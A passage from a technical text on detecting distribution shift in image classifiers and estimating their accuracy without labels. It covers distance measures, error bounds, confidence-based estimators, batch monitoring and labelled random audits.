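Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points. They checked whether a result could be due to chance with a permutation test, which repeatedly splits the pooled images into two random sets and counts how often the MMD is at least as large as the original. They used at most 1,000 images because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. With 50 images, MMD detected 22% of their simulated shifts when computed on raw pixels and 40% when computed on vectors from a small untrained network.

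The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the vectors of one dataset to turn it into the other. For two sets of n images, with π(i) as the partner of image i:

Wasserstein distance = minimum over all pairings π of (1/n) × Σ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖

Finding the best pairing is slow for large datasets. With long vectors, even two random halves of one dataset lie some distance apart unless each half contains a huge number of images.

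Another option is to train a domain classifier, a network that predicts which dataset an image came from. Rabanser and colleagues trained one on half of the images from each dataset, tested it on the other half, and used a binomial test to check whether its accuracy differed from the 50% expected from guessing. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of images from both sets, the corresponding distance is 2(1 − 2e), which runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. A weakness is that the network may use any difference between the datasets, including sensor noise or a logo in the corner. The method also needs many images. In the same experiments, it detected 21% of the simulated shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

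A simpler test did better, with 47% and 79%. It compares the softmax scores that the classifier under test gives to the two datasets. For each class, it finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test), using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of classes. A team can therefore detect shifts with the classifier it already has, without training a second network.

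Nearest-neighbour similarity gives each test image t its own number, the cosine similarity to the closest image x in the training set:

s(t) = maximum over training images x of cos(t, x)

This method works like the search for near-duplicates, but it uses the whole range of similarities instead of only the highest. A team can report the average similarity or the share of images below some threshold. As in that search, the result depends on the network that supplies the vectors. Adding training images can raise s(t) but never lower it, even if the classifier learns nothing useful from them.

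A Fréchet distance of 40 can be judged large or small only against a baseline. To get one, the team should calculate the distance between two random subsets of one dataset, using the same feature network and the same number of images.

### The total variation bound

Let P be the distribution behind the test set and Q the distribution behind the operating data, each covering images together with their correct labels. Let R_P and R_Q be the misclassification rates of one fixed classifier on the two distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event A:

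TV(P, Q) = maximum over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

One possible event is that the classifier gives an image the wrong label. Its probability is R_P under P and R_Q under Q, and the difference between the two can't exceed the maximum, so:

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This bound holds for every classifier and every kind of shift, including a concept shift, because the labels are part of both distributions. It is useful when an engineer knows that only a small share of operating images is unusual. Suppose the error rate on the test distribution is 0.5%, 99% of the operating images come from that distribution, and nobody knows anything about the remaining 1%. Even if the classifier mislabels all of them, the operating error rate is at most 0.99 × 0.5% + 1%, or about 1.5%.

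For most pairs of image datasets, however, the bound is useless because the distance is close to its maximum of 100 percentage points. If a domain classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of images from both sets, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy, the distance between two hospitals' datasets is at least 99.8 points, and the bound allows almost any error rate at the second hospital.

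Two datasets can be far apart even when a classifier trained to distinguish them has a low accuracy a, because 2a − 1 is only a lower limit on the distance. When Recht and colleagues trained a network to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, its accuracy of 53.1% implied a distance of at least 6.2 points. But the accuracy of their random-features classifier fell by 15.4 points from the old images to the new ones. Unless chance or tuning caused much of that fall, the true distance was at least 15.4 points, and the network detected less than half of it.

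### Equal distances and unequal errors

An example with two features shows how little the distance between datasets can determine about error. Two classes are equally common. The first feature follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each class, centred at −3 for one and +3 for the other. The second feature has the same normal distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The classifier uses only the first feature and puts its threshold at 0.

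Now both classes move by the same amount in the same direction, while the classifier stays as it is. For a move of size k along the first axis, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate is:

error = ½ × Φ(−3 + k) + ½ × Φ(−3 − k)

The total variation distance is 2Φ(k/2) − 1, the Wasserstein distance is k, and the Fréchet distance is k², no matter which axis the classes move along.

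| Move | Wasserstein | Fréchet | Total variation (points) | Error, first axis | Error, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 1.14% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 68 | 7.9% | 0.13% |

A move of 2 along the first axis makes errors almost 60 times as common, while the same move along the second axis does not change the error rate. Both moves are the same distance on all three measures. For a move of 1, the total variation bound allows the error rate to rise by up to 38 percentage points, but it rises by 1 point along the first axis and not at all along the second.

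A distance also has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether the error will rise or fall. If the two classes move apart, to −4 and +4, the total variation distance is again 38 points, but the error falls to 0.003%. A similar shift may explain why Continental's network made fewer errors on the German driving images than on the American ones.

### Ben-David and colleagues' bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give two reasons for not using total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and it counts differences that no classifier of the kind in use could react to. Their alternative covers problems with two classes. Let S be the distribution that supplied the training data, T the new distribution, h the classifier, and H the set of all classifiers that training could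 have produced. With probability at least 1 − δ:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

- R_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the original distribution. An in-distribution test can estimate it.
- d(S, T) measures how differently pairs of classifiers in H disagree on the two sets of images. For any two classifiers, take the share of images on which they give different labels in S and in T. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares. It needs no labels.
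- The square-root term allows for chance in the sample of m unlabelled images from each distribution. The number v, called the VC dimension, describes how flexible the classifiers in H are.
- λ is the lowest total error, R_S + R_T, that any single classifier in H could achieve. It is small only if one classifier could do well on both distributions.

In the example with a move of 1 along the first axis, let H contain every possible threshold on that axis. Half of d is then 19.1 points, and λ is 0.64 points because a threshold at 0.5 has an error of 0.32% on each distribution. With unlimited images, the bound is 0.13% + 19.1% + 0.64%, or about 20%. This is roughly half the bound from total variation, but still far above the true error of 1.14%.

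A move along the second axis doesn't change the output of any threshold on the first axis, so d is 0 and the bound is only 0.40%. This is the advantage of a distance that depends on the classifiers. But a neural network can use every feature it receives. If H includes classifiers that use the second axis, half of d is 38 points again, even if the trained network doesn't use that axis.

The sampling term loosens the bound further. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source and δ = 5%, the term adds about 970 percentage points to the bound. With ten million from each, it still adds 29 points. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results.

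λ is the term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new distribution. If cats and dogs swap labels, as in the earlier example of concept shift, d is 0, but every classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 100 points. A team could estimate λ by labelling enough operating images, but it could then measure its classifier's error rate on those images directly and would have no need of the bound. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for their reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for books and for kitchen equipment. Whether it is negligible for road signs in a new country depends on whether the signs mean the same there, and unlabelled photographs can't settle that.

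Even the distance is hard to bound from above, as a guarantee requires. A domain classifier provides only a lower limit, because a better one might separate the datasets further. A team that puts a domain classifier's result into the formula and leaves out λ therefore has only a rough indicator, not a guarantee.

The distance between datasets indicated error reasonably well on the reviews. Classifiers trained on types of product more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

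### When error rises with distance

The link between distance and error is clearest when only one property of the images changes. Sikar and Garcez changed the brightness of images from a simulated road by adding a constant between −120 and +120 to every pixel value. Their network steered a car, so it output a steering angle instead of a class label. It clearly failed to steer at +120 and was at its limit at +80. They treated changes of up to 40 as safe.

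At a change of 40, the overlap between one image's histogram and that of its altered copy was about 0.40. The researchers therefore proposed that, on the road, the system compare the camera image with a random training image and hand control to a human if the overlap is 0.40 or less. The equivalent limits were 0.60 for relative entropy and 0.30 for the Bhattacharyya distance.

The rule works less well when the two images are different frames. Sikar and Garcez published overlaps for 20 random pairs. At brightness changes of ±80, all 40 overlaps were below 0.40, so the rule would rightly reject every image. But at the supposedly safe changes of ±40, 14 of the 40 overlaps were also below 0.40. In 10 of the 20 pairs, making one frame brighter or darker by 40 increased the overlap, because the two frames already differed in brightness. A comparison with the whole training set would probably be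 more stable than one with a single random image, but it still wouldn't detect a new type of vehicle if the brightness stayed the same.

Similarity to the training data in feature space can separate easy images from hard ones within a single test set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar each image in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, was to its nearest neighbour among the LAION web images used to train a version of CLIP. The model was 35% accurate on drawings with a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% accurate on those with a similarity close to 1.

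This correlation doesn't show that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy. A cat drawn in the usual way may have many close matches on the web but be easy to recognise even without them. Testing whether the similar images caused the higher accuracy requires removing them and retraining the network.

### Retraining CLIP without the similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from a set of about 200 million LAION images so that the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch were no closer to it than to ImageNet's training set. For each drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million images.

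The retrained CLIP classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly, down from 50.2%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would reach about 14%. Deleting the closest images therefore removed about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity was one cause of CLIP's accuracy but couldn't explain most of it, and they suggested that the scale and diversity of the training data mattered more.

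The experiment had a gap, which the researchers pointed out themselves. If the test image was a drawing of a dog, the procedure deleted similar drawings of dogs but left drawings of other things. The network could still learn from those what drawings look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether this mattered. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images in a set that the first study had pruned against six test sets were renditions. They then trained new versions of CLIP from scratch, each on 57 million images:

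| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The strict sorting had also removed ambiguous images, but the last row shows that adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy.

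The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the later study challenges the earlier conclusion. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the training data included that kind of image at all, and little on whether it included a close match for each test image. Nearest-neighbour similarity doesn't separate these effects because it depends on both the object and the style.

The same could happen with fog. If a team deletes the training images most similar to its foggy test images, the network can still learn about fog from thousands of other foggy images. A small change in accuracy would then be weak evidence of how the network would perform if it had never seen fog.

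### Unusual images that the classifier gets right

In one study of radar images, distance and error clearly moved in opposite directions. For *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to recognise ten classes of target. The training images came from a radar simulator, with heavy random noise added so that the networks would also work on real radar images.

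To find outliers, Rainey and colleagues scaled each feature vector to length 1 and measured its distance to the nearest vector in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They chose a threshold distance that about 1% of the reference images exceeded, and flagged any new image that exceeded it. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined closely.

| Images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
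|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar radar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, steeper radar angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The simulated images without noise had far more outliers than the real images taken at a similar angle, but the networks made fewer errors on the simulated images. Removing the noise probably moved the images in a direction that hardly affects the label, like the second axis in the earlier example. The results in the last row are less certain because they cover only 114 images in two classes, but the network with the most outliers at the steeper angle was also the most accurate there.

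Rainey and colleagues also tested whether the networks that flagged fewer images in each set were more accurate on that set. Across all 50 networks, the correlation was significant only for the real images at the similar angle, at 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. For the other three sets it was between −0.13 and 0.26. A weak relationship may still exist there, because with 50 networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These correlations compare different networks on the same images. The table is better evidence of whether a single network does worse on a more distant dataset.

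Among the real images at the similar angle, the four networks were each 10 to 24 points less accurate on the flagged ones. A flag may therefore be a reason to look at a single image more closely, even though the share of flagged images is a poor guide to a dataset's error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that did no harm. In one test, they used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with angles up to 175 degrees in one dataset and from 180 degrees in the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. They even found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. With enough images, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. A very small p-value is strong evidence that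 a shift exists, but the shift may still be tiny.

### Sound uses of a distance

None of this evidence supports converting a distance into an error rate, or treating a small distance as proof that the old error rate still holds. Some methods predict accuracy by combining the distance with the network's confidence scores, but that is a different calculation. A distance is more useful for deciding which images to collect, label and test.

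Nearest-neighbour similarity is useful for finding conditions that the training or test set doesn't cover. The team sorts operating images by their similarity to the existing dataset and looks through the few hundred least similar. If many of them show wet roads at night, someone should check how many such images the dataset contains. If the records don't include this information, the team can use the second CLIP study's method, which is to label a few thousand images by hand, train a small classifier to recognise the condition, and run it on the whole dataset.

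The count needs a correction because a strict classifier misses many images. In validation, 98% of the images selected by that study's photograph classifier were photographs, but it found only 41% of all photographs. Suppose a fog classifier selects 500 training images, of which 98% show fog, and finds 40% of all foggy images. About 490 of the selected images show fog, so the dataset contains roughly 490 / 0.4 = 1,225 foggy images. Both percentages must come from a random sample of the same dataset, because the share of correct selections falls when the condition is rarer.

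A team can also use a distance to compare two candidate test sets. Suppose the Fréchet distance to a sample of operating images is 62 for test set A and 31 for test set B, while two random samples of operating images are 9 apart. All samples are the same size, and the same network produces the vectors. B is the better starting point, but the team should find out why A is further away. If A has too few night images, and its distance falls to 33 once the team corrects their share, the corrected set may be just as suitable as B. If the difference comes from the camera's colour settings, it may not affect the error rate, and the team can check this with a small labelled test.

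The third use is to trigger new tests after deployment. Each week, the team calculates the distance between that week's operating images and the test set. It sets a threshold based on the distances in weeks when labelled checks found the expected error rate. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the team labels a random sample of the new images and measures the error rate again, so a false alarm only leads to some extra labelling.

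Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, to find out sooner whether a shift is harmful. In their experiments, they needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Because these images are chosen for being unusual, the image classifier's error rate on them is not its error rate in operation.

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only one image in ten, their best method detected 28% of the shifts with 200 images and 66% with 10,000. If the classifier mislabels half of the images in a new condition that makes up 1% of operation, the overall error rate rises by up to half a percentage point, which would double a rate of 0.5%, yet the distance between the datasets may hardly change. The team should therefore label a random sample of operating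 images at regular intervals, even if the distance has not changed.

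## Estimating accuracy on images that have no labels

Operating images have no labels. To learn the error rate on them, a team can pay people to label a sample or try to estimate the rate from the images and the network's outputs alone. An estimate without labels takes only computing time, so a team could repeat it every day for every vehicle. But every such method relies on an assumption about how the operating images differ from the test images, and the team can't confirm that assumption without labels.

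### Two error rates for the same images

Suppose a test set has 500 images of cyclists and 500 of pedestrians. A classifier answers "cyclist" whenever it detects wheels and "pedestrian" otherwise. Wheels are visible in 400 of the cyclist images and in none of the pedestrian images, so the classifier mislabels 100 of the 1,000 images, or 10%. In operation, 64% of the images show wheels and 36% don't. Two explanations fit these figures exactly:

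| What stayed the same | Cyclists in operation | Operating error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in six images without wheels shows a cyclist (covariate shift) | 70% | 36% × 1/6 = 6% |
| One in five cyclists has hidden wheels (label shift) | 80% | 80% × 1/5 = 16% |

The images and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which rate is right. The team would need outside information, such as a traffic count.

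Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, without restrictions on which classifiers are possible, the labelled test data and the unlabelled operating images determine the accuracy only if they also determine the probability of each label for a given image in operation, p(y|x). Determining p(y|x) requires an assumption about the shift, and a method that is right under one assumption can be wrong under another. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on such estimates makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. But in operation, a change in traffic and a fault in the camera can easily happen together.

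### How the estimators work

Most estimators start from the network's confidence, which is its highest softmax score for an image. The simplest uses the average confidence on the operating images as the estimate of accuracy. This estimate is correct if the network is calibrated on those images, meaning that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise for other values. Developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant before the softmax step. They choose the constant using the validation set, but Garg and colleagues point out that calibration on that set generally doesn't carry over to a new kind of image.

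Difference of confidences corrects for a network that is always somewhat too confident:

estimated error = validation error + (average confidence on validation images − average confidence on operating images)

If the validation error is 2% and the average confidence falls from 97% in validation to 94% on the unlabeled images, the estimated error on those images is 5%. This assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does.

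Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, uses a cut-off instead of an average:

1. Measure the error rate on the validation set.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of validation images with a confidence below t equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of operating images with a confidence below t. This share is the estimated error rate.

The method assumes that the number of misclassified images above the threshold equals the number of correctly classified images below it, as it did on the validation set.

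The model agreement method trains a second network on the same images from a different random start. The estimated error rate is the share of operating images that the two networks label differently. This assumes that the networks disagree as often as each is wrong, which fails when both make the same mistake. A variant called agreement-on-the-line uses many networks. It fits a line relating how often pairs of networks agree on the old images to how often they agree on the new ones, and assumes that accuracy follows the same line.

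### A worked example of thresholded confidence

Here are invented confidence scores for ten validation images and two sets of ten operating images. The first operating set was recorded in fog. The second shows people on foot and on electric scooters, which do not appear in the network's training images.

| Images | Scores when the label is right | Scores when the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.55 |
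| Fog | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.83, 0.76 | 0.86, 0.68, 0.57, 0.44 |
| Scooters | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91, 0.62 |

The validation error is 20%, so two of the ten validation scores must be below the threshold. Any value between 0.70 and 0.85 works, such as 0.80. Four of the fog scores are below 0.80, which gives an estimated error of 40%. This matches the true error, although the method counted one correct image (0.76) as an error and missed one real error (0.86).

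Only one of the scooter scores is below 0.80, so the estimate is 10%, but the true error rate is 60%. The network is confident that scooter riders are pedestrians. The other methods based on confidence fail on the scooters too:

| Method | Fog | Scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 40% | 10% |
| Difference of confidences | 29% | 16% |
| Average confidence | 21% | 8% |
| True error rate | 40% | 60% |

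All three error estimates for the scooters are lower than the validation error, so a team that relied on them would conclude that the classifier had improved. A second network trained on the same images would probably also classify the riders as pedestrians, so the agreement method would miss the errors too.

For very accurate classifiers, the threshold also depends on very few images. With a validation error of 0.5% and 2,000 validation images, it depends on the ten lowest scores. The number of errors in a sample that size varies by about a third from chance alone, and the estimate has the same uncertainty even if there is no shift.

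### How large the errors of the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. This version of thresholded confidence uses a score based on all the softmax outputs, not just the highest. LIVING-17 and NONLIVING-26 use ImageNet images with broad classes, so the test images can include subtypes that were absent from training, such as new breeds of dog.

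| Test images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two networks' disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, new dates and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| LIVING-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
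| NONLIVING-26, unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its errors were much larger for unfamiliar kinds, like the scooters. Even its smallest error, 0.8 points, is too large for a system with a claimed error rate of 0.5%.

Labelled images from other shifts only partly improve accuracy estimates. Garg and colleagues fitted a line between estimated and true accuracy on shifted images of familiar kinds, then applied it to unfamiliar kinds in LIVING-17. This reduced the average error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had a lower error (10.2 points) without any fitting. A team that calibrates an estimator on fog and snow therefore can't expect it to work for a new type of vehicle.

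### Results by type of shift in ODP-Bench

Yu and colleagues built ODP-Bench because earlier studies had tested mostly on a few datasets, often with artificial corruptions. The benchmark applies ten methods of estimating accuracy to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of which contain text instead of images. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order. They called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

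| Dataset | Type of shift | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
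| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. That is a fair summary of the CIFAR results, but only four methods were effective on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, while nine were effective on the natural photographs of NICO++. At least half of the methods were effective on the same dataset in only 8 of the benchmark's 29 datasets.

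The type of shift seems to matter more than whether it is natural. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its new backgrounds change the images but hardly change which label goes with which image. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Networks learn this as a shortcut and label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested each category of another dataset separately, which creates subgroups without such a shortcut. There, the average correlation over five methods was 0.64 to 0.79.

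Some methods ranked the models almost backwards. Confidence optimal transport (COT) estimates error from the distance between the classifier's outputs on the new images and the class frequencies in the validation set. Its correlation was −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds, where the new images show only waterbirds photographed on land. This is probably because each of these test sets contains a single class. A perfect classifier would give every image the same label, which is very different from the validation set's mix, so COT would estimate a high error rate. The approach can do well when the class mix stays closer to the expected one. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a related method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels, and most of its estimates were off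 by less than 10 points.

A high rank correlation also doesn't mean the estimates are accurate, since a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly.

### Newer estimators

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) argues that softmax discards useful information, since two different sets of raw outputs can give the same softmax scores. Its method therefore uses the raw outputs. It places reference points among the outputs for the validation images and learns whether the network tends to be right or wrong near each one. For each operating image, it combines the influence of the nearby points into a probability that the network's label is right. The average of these probabilities over all operating images is the estimated accuracy. If an output is far from every reference point, the method assumes that the network is guessing.

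| Test images | Thresholded confidence, average error (points) | ALSA, average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Waterbirds | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| MNIST-M, digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Office-31, objects from three image sources | 41.6 | 7.8 |

ALSA avoids the very large errors, but it is less accurate than thresholded confidence on ImageNet-V2 and on both sets of corruptions. A team would have to know which kind of shift it faces to choose the better method.

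Another approach uses evidence from outside the classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts CLIP's scores to a scale similar to the classifier's, then combines the two sets of scores, giving more weight to whichever network is more confident. The combined scores substitute for the correct labels. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next best method, and the new method came first on 6 of 18 datasets. With a different outside network in place of CLIP, the average error was 7.3 points. An outside network could catch the scooters if its training images included some, but it also introduces its own mistakes, and an improvement of 0.2 points is too small to change what the estimates can be used for.

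These estimates can help a team decide where to spend its labelling budget. If the estimated error is 3% in one city and 9% in another, the team could reasonably start with the second. The first city still needs a labelled sample, because errors the classifier makes with high confidence would make the city's estimated error too low.

### Monitoring batches of images in operation

A monitor has an easier task than an estimator. It only has to detect that the images or outputs have changed, without calculating a new error rate. A simple monitor is KS(conf), which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a network's confidence scores. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of scores in a large validation set and that in a batch of m operating images exceeds a limit. For a false alarm rate α, the limit is about:

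limit = √(−0.5 × ln(α/2) / m)

With batches of 1,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 0.051. If 20% of the validation scores and 27% of the operating scores are below 0.80, the gap is at least 0.07 and the monitor raises an alarm. With batches of 100, the limit would be 0.163 and the same gap wouldn't trigger an alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor that tests one batch an hour raises about seven false alarms a month.

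The test can also detect a frozen camera. If every image in the batch is the same, all the scores are equal and the gap is at least 0.5. But the formula holds only for independent images, so a monitor that uses successive video frames will raise too many alarms unless the team draws each batch from different times and places.

Testing a batch doesn't solve the problem of rare conditions. If scooters appear in 1% of operating images and nothing else changes, no gap can exceed 0.01. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would require a batch of more than 26,000 images and a validation set much larger than that.

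*SafeML*, a monitoring method from 2020, measures the distance between the distributions of the input features in training and in operation, separately for each class. The system carries on if the distance is small, and switches to another method or prompts a human to take over if it is large. The tests covered simple two-feature problems and simulated network traffic, not images. On one of the simple problems, *SafeML* also converted distances into estimated accuracies for five classifiers. One distance measure gave estimates of 98.6% to 99.7% for all five. Four of them were at least 97% accurate even in their worst test round, but the fifth fell to 50.8%, about as good as guessing. The distance was nearly the same for all five because it depends mainly on the data, not on how well a classifier handles them.

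### Shift detection beside actual accuracy

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured both shift detection and accuracy. They trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then tested them on matching classes from two others, AID and UC Merced. The matching classes differ between AID and UC Merced, so each has its own baseline.

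| Network | Error, original source | Error, AID | Error, original source | Error, UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 11.8% | 1.8% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 9.0% | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |

Both shifts raised the error rate to between three and nine times its original value. Almansour and Tonguz ran eight tests from two free software libraries on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the tests differed a lot. With ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance test often missed it in small batches. The reported detection rate counts only batches of shifted images, so it doesn't show how often the tests raise false alarms.

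They also tested six methods that score each image separately, using ResNet-18 and UC Merced. The probability that a method scored a randomly chosen new image as more unusual than a familiar one was between 71% and 77%, where guessing gives 50%. A threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly got 83% to 88% of the other group wrong. ResNet-18 labelled 84% of the UC Merced images correctly, so even a method that perfectly detected images from the new source would have predicted errors poorly. Rejecting all of those images would have discarded about five correct labels for each error avoided.

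An alarm therefore doesn't indicate how much the error rate has changed. On the same UC Merced photographs, ResNet-18 made almost twice as many errors as ViT-B/16. Other shifts don't reduce accuracy at all, such as the rotated objects that Rabanser and colleagues detected. In the invented scores above, scooters and fog would both trigger KS(conf) in a large batch, but the scooter scores are higher than the validation scores, so an engineer might well dismiss the alarm as a sign of easier images.

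Harmful shifts can also go undetected. The clearest case is a concept shift in which only the correct labels change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the labels change at random. No monitor of images or scores can detect such a shift, however large the batch.

### Labelling a random sample

The only general way to estimate accuracy on the images a system receives in operation is to label some of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem: old labels and new unlabelled inputs are not enough when the shift is unrestricted, but a labelled audit is.

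The sample must be random. The team can program the vehicles to save images at random times, whatever the classifier's confidence and whether or not an alarm went off, and spread the sample over many drives. If an object is too small or too obscured by fog to recognise, the team should keep the image, because annotators can often identify the object from later frames, taken when the vehicle was closer.

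Rearranging the earlier formula for the half-width w of a 95% confidence interval gives the number of independent images that the team needs for an expected error rate e:

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / w²

Estimating an error rate of 2% to within half a point takes about 3,000 labeled images. If two people each spend ten seconds on every image, the labeling takes about 17 hours in total. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of a point takes 12,000 images and 67 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a company with vehicles on the road, and the estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about the type of shift.

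Measuring error rates for rare classes takes many more labels. If one traffic sign in a hundred is a stop sign, a random sample of 3,000 signs contains about 30 stop signs. To measure a false negative rate of 5% to within 2 points, the team needs about 456 stop signs, which means labelling some 46,000 random images over more than 250 hours. The team can save time by labelling a larger share of the images that look somewhat like stop signs and a smaller share of the others, as long as it records both shares and corrects for them. It can't label only the images that the classifier calls stop signs, because that would leave out every stop sign the classifier missed.

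The number of labelled images needed also rises with the number of classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* analyses classifiers that output a set of possible labels. In that analysis, the number of labelled images grows in proportion to K log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the required precision. For the same precision, going from 10 classes to the 43 in the German traffic-sign dataset takes about seven times as many labels.

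Label-free estimates can reduce this cost when a team combines them with a labelled sample, a technique called prediction-powered inference:

corrected error = (estimated error on all images) + (true error − estimated error on the labelled images)

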